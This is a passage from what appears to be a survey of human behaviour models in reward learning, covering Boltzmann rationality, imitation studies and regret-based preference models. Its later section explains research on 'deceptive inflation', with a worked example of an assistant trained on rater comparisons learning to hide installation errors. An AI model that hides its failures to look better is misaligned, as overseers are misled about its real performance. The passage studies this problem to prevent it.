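All this assumes unlimited data, and the extra information in the noisy models comes from events that can be very rare. If dropping the mug gives 10 less reward than walking on, a carrier with β = 1 drops it about once in 22,000 decisions. A real person will drop a few mugs for other reasons well before making that many decisions, and the learner will treat each drop as evidence of how bad the person thinks dropping a mug is.

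### Why counting actions cannot test the Boltzmann rule

The Boltzmann rule can fit any set of action frequencies exactly, as long as every action sometimes occurs. We can construct a reward function that makes a person's record Boltzmann-rational by using the log-ratios of the frequencies in each situation as the differences in value between actions, choosing any value for the situation itself, and calculating the rewards from these values. The same construction works for maximum causal entropy.

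This lets a learner find a reward function for behaviour that has nothing to do with rewards. Suppose a log has one entry per second, and the mug carrier usually stands in the study for nine seconds, thinking about something else, before she leaves by the hall door. Standing still then appears in the log nine times as often as leaving. With β = 1 and the usual reward of 10 for the dishwasher, the rule makes the value of standing still log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the value of leaving. To fit this difference, the learner has to assign a reward of about 1 to each second she stands there. Standing in the study for ever would then return 10.3 and delivering the mug only 8.1, so a robot that maximised this reward function would never leave the room.

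A learner that considers only reward functions built from a few features may fail to fit such a record, which would at least be a warning. Otherwise, researchers need more than frequencies to test the rule. If they already know what a person wants, they can check whether the rule predicts what she does. They can also check whether her actions depend on anything besides her current situation, which none of the three standard models allows.

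### Predicting players whose goal is known

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tested a noisy model on people whose goal they assumed they knew. They used recordings of pairs playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. Each game lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps, and took place in one of three kitchens. At every step, a program predicted a player's next action from the game so far. Laidlaw and Dragan scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when the program gives more probability to the actions people take.

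They call their noisy model Boltzmann rationality, although the policy they compute from it is the maximum-causal-entropy one. This policy predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. A policy that a program learned by playing with itself to maximize the score did no better. A network trained to copy other people's games did much better than both.

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. At nearly seven time steps a second, a player who pauses for half a second to look at the screen produces about three stays. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the stays from the data and the predictions, the noisy model did better, though still worse than the network trained on people. Much of its failure therefore seems to come from mispredicting when people move, and less from mispredicting where they go.

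Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10, the lowest value at which simulated players still achieved anything, rather than fitting it to the people in the recordings. A lower β would have moved the predictions towards random guessing, which predicted people's moves no worse than β = 10 did. But simulated players with such a low β deliver almost no soup, while real players do deliver it. No single β seems to describe people who make this many odd moves and still deliver soup.

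Laidlaw and Dragan blame the standard model's assumption that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. They give the example of a commuter who can take three routes to work, of which B is the best, and who takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because once the goal is known, her past choices don't affect its prediction. Real people repeat their choices out of habit, muscle memory or a fixed misunderstanding. In the Overcooked recordings, some players returned to the same position several times in one game and made the same poor move each time, while the model kept predicting the better move.

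Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, has the person choose a whole policy once and then stick to it. The probability of choosing policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Suppose the mug carrier has only two policies to choose from, "always the hall" with a return of 8.1 and "always the living room" with a return of 7. With β = 1, both versions of the rule predict a 75 per cent chance of the hall on the first trip. If she crosses the carpet on that trip, the ordinary rule still gives the hall 75 per cent on the next one, and the policy version gives it zero. (The full version also includes policies that mix the two doors, so its predictions change more gradually.) A learner that uses the ordinary rule to infer rewards would count four repeats of one habit as four separate pieces of evidence about what the person wants.

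Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a game like Overcooked. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy, sampled 50,000 policies from it and had each one play one game. They then trained a second network on those games to predict a player's next action from earlier actions. This second network predicted real players nearly as well as the network trained on human data, although its own training included no human games.

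As a check, they repeated the procedure with policies sampled without regard to the score. This version seemed to work about as well, but largely because it kept predicting "stay", and it did badly once they removed the stays. So knowing the players' goal helps to predict their moves, which is encouraging for reward learning in general, even though the standard rule makes poor use of that knowledge.

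The test treated the game's score as the players' known goal, but they may also have wanted other things, such as to have fun. The model also treats the two players as one agent who picks two actions at a time, so it can't represent a player who hesitates because she can't guess what her partner will do next. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to infer rewards more accurately, but they left testing that to future work.

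### Adversarial imitation with two kinds of demonstrator

Researchers often test imitation algorithms on demonstrations by trained agents. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and, among other things, checked whether such demonstrations are a good substitute for human ones.

Adversarial imitation trains two programs against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a step of behaviour came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner uses reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from D, to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. This reward keeps changing during training, and it measures resemblance to the demonstrator's behaviour rather than estimating what the demonstrator wants.

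Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks, each pairing an environment with a type of demonstrator. In five, a simulated body had to run or walk. In three more, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail, with trained agents as demonstrators. The last two repeated the door and hammer tasks with human demonstrations. Each learner saw only every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues set more than 50 design choices at random for each learner and scored it by its average return during training. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores among the learners that used it, roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

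The best reward formula depended on who had given the demonstrations. With trained agents as demonstrators, it was

log D − log(1 − D)

and with people it was

−log(1 − D)

If the discriminator assigns a 99 per cent probability that a step came from the demonstrator, both formulas give a reward of about 4.6. If it assigns a probability of one in a million, the first gives −13.8 and the second almost exactly 0. Under the first formula, there is no limit to the penalty for doing things that the demonstrator never does.

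Orsini and colleagues suspect that limited penalties work better with human data because the learner could not have matched the people exactly. The people decided when a recording was over, and some took more than 200 steps, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200. In theory, the formula that works best with human data makes the learner minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and has a maximum value. The other formula corresponds to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits even one situation that the demonstrator never visits.

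The second formula also favours long episodes, because it never gives a negative reward. This bias can't easily explain its success here, since all the learner's episodes on the door and hammer tasks had the same length.

Giving the discriminator the actions as well as the situations improved results in most tasks when the demonstrations came from trained agents, but made them worse when the demonstrations came from people. Orsini and colleagues again suspect the time limit, because a learner that has to make the same movement at a different speed needs different actions.

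Regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its examples), smaller discriminators and slower learning all helped more with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues infer that networks overfit more easily to the idiosyncrasies of people than to those of trained agents.

Orsini and colleagues suggest two general differences between people and trained agents that may explain their results. First, people may do several different things in the same situation. For instance, if someone stands idle for a while to think and then acts, idling has a very high probability in that situation in the recording, and the useful action has a very low one. Second, people's actions may depend on more than the current situation. However, the results could also come from the mismatch in when episodes end.

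Other features of the study make the comparison harder to interpret. It covers only two environments with human data, which Orsini and colleagues say makes general conclusions difficult. The reward they used for scoring did not quite match the people's goals. On the door task, it is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped a little before that. Some of the hammer recordings have such low returns that they may be failures.

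The study is only indirect evidence about the standard behavioural models. The machine demonstrators on the door and hammer tasks were reinforcement-learning agents, whose actions did not come from a Boltzmann rule with a known β. In the running and walking tasks, the demonstrator was trained with an algorithm that gives a bonus for unpredictability, much as maximum causal entropy does, but those tasks had no human demonstrations for comparison. The study does show that an engineer who tuned an algorithm on the trained agents' demonstrations would have picked the wrong settings for the human ones.

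### Memory and operators of different skill

In a larger comparison from the same year, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined whether people's actions depend on the past. They recorded people remotely controlling simulated robot arms. For one task, moving a drinks can from one bin to another, they also collected demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent at regular points during its training.

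The study compared six algorithms. Behavioural cloning predicts the demonstrator's next action from the current situation. A second version adds a memory of earlier steps. BCQ is an offline reinforcement-learning method, so it also receives a success signal, estimates from the recordings how good each action is, and prefers the better ones. The table gives the best success rates these methods reached on the can task.

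| Source of the demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at various stages of training | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| One experienced operator | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Six operators of mixed skill | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| The two least experienced operators | 57% | 92% | 29% |

Memory raised the success rate by four percentage points with the agent's demonstrations and by 35 with those of the two least experienced operators. We would expect this if the operators' next action depended on what they had just been doing. Memory could also help by letting the program recognise which of the two operators it is copying. That can't be the whole explanation, because memory also raised the success rate from 17 to 71 per cent with the recordings of a single experienced operator, on a longer task where two arms pass a hammer between them. Memory didn't always help. On the hardest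 task, hanging up a tool, the program with memory did worse than the one without it when given exact object positions, but much better when working from camera images.

BCQ beats cloning on the agent's demonstrations and loses to it on all the human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning handles mixed-quality machine data well and mixed-quality human data badly. The evidence on machine data is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because CQL, the other standard offline method they tried, succeeded 1 per cent of the time on the can task with the agent's data and 38 per cent with the experienced operator's.

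Source and quality are also hard to separate here. The agent's recordings mix good attempts with clumsy ones from early in its training, while the experienced operator's are nearly all good. An algorithm that picks out the better actions, such as BCQ, therefore has more to gain from the agent's recordings. To check this, Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. BCQ reached 45 per cent on these recordings and plain cloning reached 64, so mixed quality alone is not enough to make BCQ work. The agent's recordings may also have covered more kinds of action, because a half-trained agent tries many things that no person would.

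### Comparisons since 2023

In 2023, robotics seemed to have a very clear example of a component that algorithms need only when they learn from human data. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, a method that predicts a whole sequence of actions at once. One reason for this design is that demonstrations can contain pauses. A program that uses only the current situation has no information about how long a pause has lasted, but it can learn a sequence that includes the pause and the movement after it. ACT also has an encoder, an extra network meant to absorb the differences between human demonstrations. Without the encoder, the average success rate on two simulated tasks fell from 35.3 to 2 per cent with human demonstrations, but hardly changed with demonstrations by a programmed controller.

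In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) repeated the experiment with the original code and did not reproduce the 33-point drop. Across ten pairs of training runs on the original human recordings, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95 per cent confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). A small benefit is still possible, but a loss as large as the original is far outside that range. The cause of the original result remains unknown. Kang found that the length of training and the rule for choosing which saved version of a policy to evaluate could each change whether the encoder appeared to help or hurt.

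Orsini and colleagues also found that the best design depends on who gave the demonstrations. Their result is less likely to be an accident of one training setup, because they sampled many setups at random. It is just as vulnerable to the peculiarities of two sets of human recordings, so it would be good to repeat the study on more.

Kang's results support the simpler claim that human demonstrations are harder to learn from. With the original code, 50 demonstrations and long training, the complete ACT model inserted a peg into a socket 17 per cent of the time after learning from people and 50 per cent after learning from the programmed controller. In an easier task, passing a cube from one gripper to the other, the rates were 79 and 88 per cent. The two sets of recordings also differ in other ways, including episode length in the peg task. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025)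 reports a similar difficulty in a simulated lunar lander, where the established imitation methods appeared unable to learn from human demonstrations at all. However, it presents this result to show the advantage of a new method, and it averages over only three runs.

Human demonstrations can be harder to learn from than a trained agent's without being more erratic. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) compares people steering simulated robots with policies from reinforcement learning. In most of the missions, the people's performance varied less from one attempt to the next than a single trained policy's did. Someone who models people as an optimal agent with added noise would expect the opposite. In a mission that rewarded speed, the trained policies drove the robots in circles and usually found strategies that weren't available to a human operator. People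 did comparatively well at foraging, the more complex mission.

Human demonstrations also pass through a control device before they are recorded. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) defines the person as having an internal policy, which the device modifies, so the recording contains only the modified actions. The standard models have no such step, so a learner that uses them attributes the device's effects to the person. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) describes one such effect in large collections of remote-control recordings, where the operators work so slowly that robots trained on the recordings move much more slowly than people normally do. A learner that assumed the operators had chosen this pace freely would conclude that they wanted the robot to be slow.

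## What people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour

A rater who compares recordings doesn't steer anything, so clumsy controls and slips of the hand can't distort her answers. Reward learning still requires an assumption about what she is judging. If she watches whole trips, it seems natural to assume that she judges their returns. But raters often see only short segments of longer behaviour, and much of what matters may happen after a segment ends.

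The standard model ignores everything outside the segment. It keeps the Boltzmann rule but has the rater judge each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(A) − G(B)]))

Here G(A) is the partial return of segment A. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. Segment A shows it taking three steps towards the goal, and segment B shows it taking three steps away. Both have a partial return of −3, so the model predicts that raters will choose A only 50 per cent of the time.

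In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge by regret, which is how much a segment loses compared with acting optimally from its starting point:

regret(A) = Σ [ V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) ]

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [regret(B) − regret(A)]))

The sum runs over the steps of the segment, and V⋆(s) is the value of the best action in situation s. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discount, the regret simplifies to

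regret(A) = V⋆(start) − [ G(A) + V⋆(end) ]

In the example, V⋆(start) is −5. Segment A ends two steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. Segment B ends eight steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that raters will choose A 99.8 per cent of the time.

The two models also differ on luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the purchase is still a mistake under the regret model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a third model, in which raters judge by the change in expected return, G(A) + V⋆(end) − V⋆(start). Raters who judge this way give credit for good luck. When outcomes are certain, this model makes the same predictions as the regret model.

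### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on people who compared recordings of a delivery van. The van drives on a 10-by-10 grid, and each move gives a reward of −1, or −2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. An episode ends with a reward of 50 if the van reaches its destination, or −50 if it hits a sheep.

The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 subjects because of their answers to a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep to no collision. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons.

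Knox and colleagues scored each model's predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Predicting 50 per cent every time scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 50, 54 and 56 per cent for the subjects' answers. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well, partly because subjects could answer "same" and no model can score below 0.69 on those answers. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

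A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant across pairs of segments. Subjects still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which partial return can't explain. The rank correlation was at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a model with separate weights for the value of the starting point, the partial return and the value of the end point. Partial return implies weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret implies −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a score of 0.55. The subjects seem to have given nearly full weight to where a segment ended but only about half weight to where it began.

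Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the subjects' comparisons and computed the best policy for each. On their scale, random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. When they tried the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between the models.

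In another test, on synthetic data, each model generated comparisons for 100 random versions of the task and then learned from its own comparisons. With 30 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance on 83 versions and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. This suggests that people's answers would be more informative if they followed the regret model, but it doesn't show that they do.

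Knox and colleagues collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return learner, and its performance on the human data depended on them. With only the first 1,437 comparisons, its policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret learner's policy scored 0.999.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In their theoretical work, Knox and colleagues found a simple cause for the failure at −12.7. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons between all pairs of segments of a given length determine which policies are optimal. This is a lower standard than recovering the reward function itself.

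Preferences based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies. Optimal segments have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the optimal segments are exactly the ones that rank highest. Those segments show the learner the best actions in every situation, and therefore the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not the rater makes errors, as long as the rater chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time and is indifferent when regrets are equal.

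When raters compare segments by partial return, even unlimited data can fail to identify the right reward. In the example of the robot five steps from its goal, suppose we change the reward for each step from −1 to +1. The partial return of every three-step segment rises by 6, so the differences between segments don't change, and neither do the rater's answers. But a robot that earns 1 per step does best by never reaching the goal. This problem arises in any task whose length depends on what the robot does, and noise in the answers doesn't remove it.

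Knox and colleagues address this by including segments in which the task ends early and filling the remaining steps with a reward of 0. Adding a constant to the rewards of the other steps then changes the comparisons. Their second round of data collection included such segments, and when they removed those segments, the partial-return learner's score fell back to −12.7.

Judging by partial return causes a different failure when raters make no errors. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives either a loss of 10 or a prize, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, an errorless rater who judges by partial return ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, so her rankings don't show which action is better. If she made Boltzmann errors, their frequency would reveal the sizes of the gaps,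 as with the comparisons of mug trips. If she judged by regret, her comparisons would show which action is better even without errors. With a prize of 11, she would prefer the risky action to the safe one even when she saw it lose.

In practice, noise can be too rare to help. Knox and colleagues simulated ten tasks in which a gamble yielded 1,000 or −50 and a safe option yielded 50. With 3,000 noisy comparisons per task, the partial-return learner did not reach near-optimal performance on any of the tasks, while the regret learner did so on all ten.

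The partial return of a single-step segment doesn't depend on the discount, so a learner can't find out from such segments how much the rater cares about later rewards. Regret depends on the discount even for one step.

These failures don't contradict Skalse and colleagues' theorem about noisy comparisons of fragments. The theorem assumes that the discount is known and that fragments can differ in length, so a constant added to the reward at every step doesn't cancel.

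Judging by regret also hides something about the reward that their comparisons reveal. Potential shaping changes Q⋆ and V⋆ by the same amount in each situation, so it never changes regret. A rater who judges by regret therefore can't show whether each step towards the goal has a reward of −1, or has a reward of 0 while each step away has −2. Here the more plausible model leaves more about the reward undecided, which fits the trade-off that Skalse and colleagues suspected.

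### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The optimal advantage of an action is Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A rater who judges by regret compares sums of these advantages, just as a rater who judges by partial return compares sums of rewards. Because the two formulas have the same form, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

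For the robot five steps from its goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. These numbers misdescribe what the person wants, since she dislikes every step equally. But if the robot uses them as its reward function, going straight to the goal is still optimal, because it earns 0 and no policy can earn more.

Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the function's highest value in every situation is exactly 0, it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount. The advantages are the true reward plus potential shaping, with V⋆ as the potential. They can also make learning easier, because the best action gets the highest reward immediately. In a simulation with 100 tasks, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true rewards.

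But an algorithm doesn't learn the advantages exactly. With segments of equal length, it can again add any constant c to every step without changing its predictions. Suppose it adds 1.5, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The robot then earns 1 each time it steps back and forth, so it can keep doing this for ever and never finish the task. In general, a round trip earns 2c − 2, so the robot still goes to the goal if c is less than 1. The opposite error occurs in tasks that should continue indefinitely, such as patrolling a building, where the robot will end the task if it can when every possible loop has a negative total.

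Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. They compared a policy that treats the learned function as a reward with one that takes the action with the highest number in each situation. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop predicted which did better. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal.

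Taking the highest-numbered action avoids the problem only if people answer by regret. If they answer by partial return, this policy ignores everything that happens after the next step. Including segments that end early is a compromise that doesn't require choosing between the models. It moves the highest number in each situation only part of the way to 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced" even so.

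These results may help explain why partial return has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly. Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers typically learn a score for single responses from human comparisons and train the chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, without counting later turns. Ignoring later turns is odd if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the response with the highest advantage is already the best one for the whole conversation. The computation is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from the success of chatbots which model describes the raters.

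### Raters who don't know the best behaviour

To judge by regret, a rater must know roughly how good the best possible behaviour would be. The subjects in the delivery study were unusually well prepared for this, since they knew the rewards and had practised the task. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to find from most positions, which made the test harder. But the study used one small map with no chance events, so it couldn't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck affects the result.

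Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often want help from AI systems because they don't know the best decision. In one of their examples, a rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a segment in which it moves left. A learner that is given the true layout and assumes she judges segments by regret will infer that she values something on the left.

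Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the rater's own estimate of what will follow:

score(A) = G(A) + V(end)

Her estimate, V, can be wrong. The learner fits V and the reward together, so it can attribute her preference for the left to V. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated raters who had the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to get reasonably close on a grid of 25 cells. Comparing segments that end in the same place speeds up learning, because V then cancels.

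The simulated raters followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the test gives no evidence about people. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model on their human data, with the correct V⋆ in place of the rater's estimate, and it did no better than regret. Some other evidence suggests that people do look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy point to a 2017 study by Christiano and co-authors, in which reward functions learned under partial return seemed to include rewards that people were only expecting.

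Assuming regret can also teach a robot bad behaviour if people actually judge by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy describe a task with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, leaving it gives zero, and every step in the bad state gives −1. A rater who judges single steps by partial return slightly prefers leaving. A learner that assumes regret infers that leaving is the best decision, and sends the robot to the bad state. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a regret learner trained on partial-return answers also did worse than a partial-return learner trained on regret answers. Partial return may therefore be the safer assumption when nobody knows how raters judge, even if regret describes them better.

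More recent work questions whether raters imagine optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that they understand how the policy in the recording behaves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater believes the agent will follow. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the inland road.

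In an experiment to test whether such beliefs matter, some participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it crash, and a control group watched no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

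The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The crash video may have made people think about danger in general as well as lowering their opinion of this car. Dandekar and colleagues point out that participants who saw the crash video also wrote more critically about the car's skills, but they wrote these comments directly after watching it. Still, everyone had the same driving clips and goal, so a model based only on optimal behaviour predicts no difference between the groups.

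Dandekar and colleagues also found, using simulated raters, that accurate beliefs about an agent don't always lead to better training. The agent moved near a cliff, and some of its moves were random. When half were random, training with raters who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 with raters who assumed the agent had perfect control. When only a tenth were random, training with raters who assumed perfect control gave the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47.

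### Endings and striking moments

All of these models add up rewards, so apart from discounting, the order of the rewards doesn't matter. Experiments on human choice suggest that order does matter to people. *Subjective functions* (2025) summarises studies from the 1990s in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when this lowered their total income. They also preferred discomfort that decreased over time to discomfort that increased.

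Regret can't explain such preferences any better than partial return can. The two models make identical predictions when both recordings are complete, start in the same state and have deterministic outcomes. For a choice between rewards of 1, 2, 3 and rewards of 3, 2, 1, both predict indifference without discounting and a preference for the falling sequence with it.

Psychologists have also proposed that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, which is known as the peak-end rule. *PREFAB* (2026) cites evidence that this strongly affects how people label their emotions afterwards. If raters judge robots this way, the learned rewards will be wrong. Suppose one recording shows three light scrapes, each worth −1, and another shows a single scrape worth −2. A rater who goes by the worst moment prefers the first recording, although its total reward is lower.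 A learner that assumes raters compare partial return will infer that the single scrape is worse than the three light ones together.

Some researchers are now building the peak-end rule into reward learning. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers two hypotheses about how people who watch a robot, and step in when it goes wrong, judge the moments before a correction. In the first, the person thinks the behaviour gets steadily worse until she intervenes. In the second, which draws on the peak-end rule, she thinks it improves to a peak and then gets worse. The two hypotheses therefore rank the moments before the peak in opposite orders. Because the timing of the peak is unknown, the learning algorithm alternates between estimating it and fitting the values.

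## What the person can see, believes and could have chosen

In a 2017 experiment, raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner that assumes the raters saw what actually happened will conclude that they wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

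All the models so far assume that the person sees everything relevant, understands how her surroundings respond to her actions, and chooses from the same options the learner considers. When one of these assumptions is false, the learner can mistake her ignorance for a preference.

### Raters who see only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case where raters see everything. As with the mug trips, Boltzmann comparisons with a known β then determine the return of every complete course of behaviour up to a shared constant, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

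Now suppose that the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, instead of the full course of events s. She has a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each course of events after seeing o, and she judges by the average return under that belief. To her, a course of events s appears to be worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where o(s) is the log that s produces and the sum runs over everything that could have happened. A learner that assumes she sees everything will learn G_obs and treat it as G.

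In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant program installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes not being told.

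The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely, so she estimates the return at −2. If the installation works half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| Policy | True average return | Average return as it appears to the rater |
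|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An assistant trained on her comparisons will hide its errors, because a visible failure has a return of −4 and hiding it produces a log that appears to have a return of −2. With these rewards, honest logging looks better to the rater only if she believes that more than five in six of these short logs hide a failure.

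She is too trusting, because an assistant that always hides its errors produces a short log only when it has failed. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour that such training can produce, both by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is 0 when there is no such excess.

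A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the reference policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Hiding errors fits the definition because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with her adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

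The software example produces overjustification if the installation works only one time in ten and the rater thinks that 90 per cent of short logs conceal a failure. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, which has a return of 1, but the rater estimates its return at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly has an average return of −2.5, and the rater's average estimate is the same. The trained assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything.

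Suppose that the same events always produce the same log, and that the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the truly best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between apparent and true return is larger for this policy than for the truly best one. That gap equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so either the overestimation is higher or the underestimation is lower.

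The theorem classifies the failures, but it doesn't show how often they happen. The numerical examples use a simulated rater who follows the Boltzmann rule exactly. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models in which deceptive behaviour emerged from training with evaluators who had a partial view or limited time.

### What remains undecided when the learner knows what the rater saw

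A learner could try to correct for the rater's partial view. If it knows her belief B exactly, it can look for a return function that explains her answers given what she saw. But more than one may do so. Let D be a change to the return function that some change in the rewards could produce. Her answers stay the same if

Σ B(s | o) · D(s) = 0 for every log o

so D can be as large as we like, provided it averages out to zero over the events she thinks might lie behind each log.

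In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The rater's comparisons therefore show only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a learner can add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the other without contradicting any of her answers. Adding the 100 to success with the messages off should again lead the assistant to hide its errors. Unlike potential shaping, this change can alter which policy is best.

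Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where the standard method had failed. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, which used the numbers in the table above, it still selected a policy that hides errors. One of the three successes also had ambiguity left over, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

The other two successes come from an example where the returns are not ambiguous. The assistant installs a package that logs nothing when it succeeds, so the rater can't tell a silent success from no attempt. But a return is a sum of rewards for separate situations, and her other comparisons provide enough information about those rewards to determine both returns. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned returns.

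In practice, nobody knows B. The learner would need the probability a particular rater assigns to every course of events after seeing each possible log, and people don't form beliefs in that much detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the rater's belief by how strongly she thinks features such as "the hand has grasped the ball" are present in the behaviour. The learner then treats her feedback as being about the behaviour she believes she saw. This is more manageable, but the work is theoretical and, by its own account, nobody has a full list of the features a person uses.

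### Acting well on a false picture of the world

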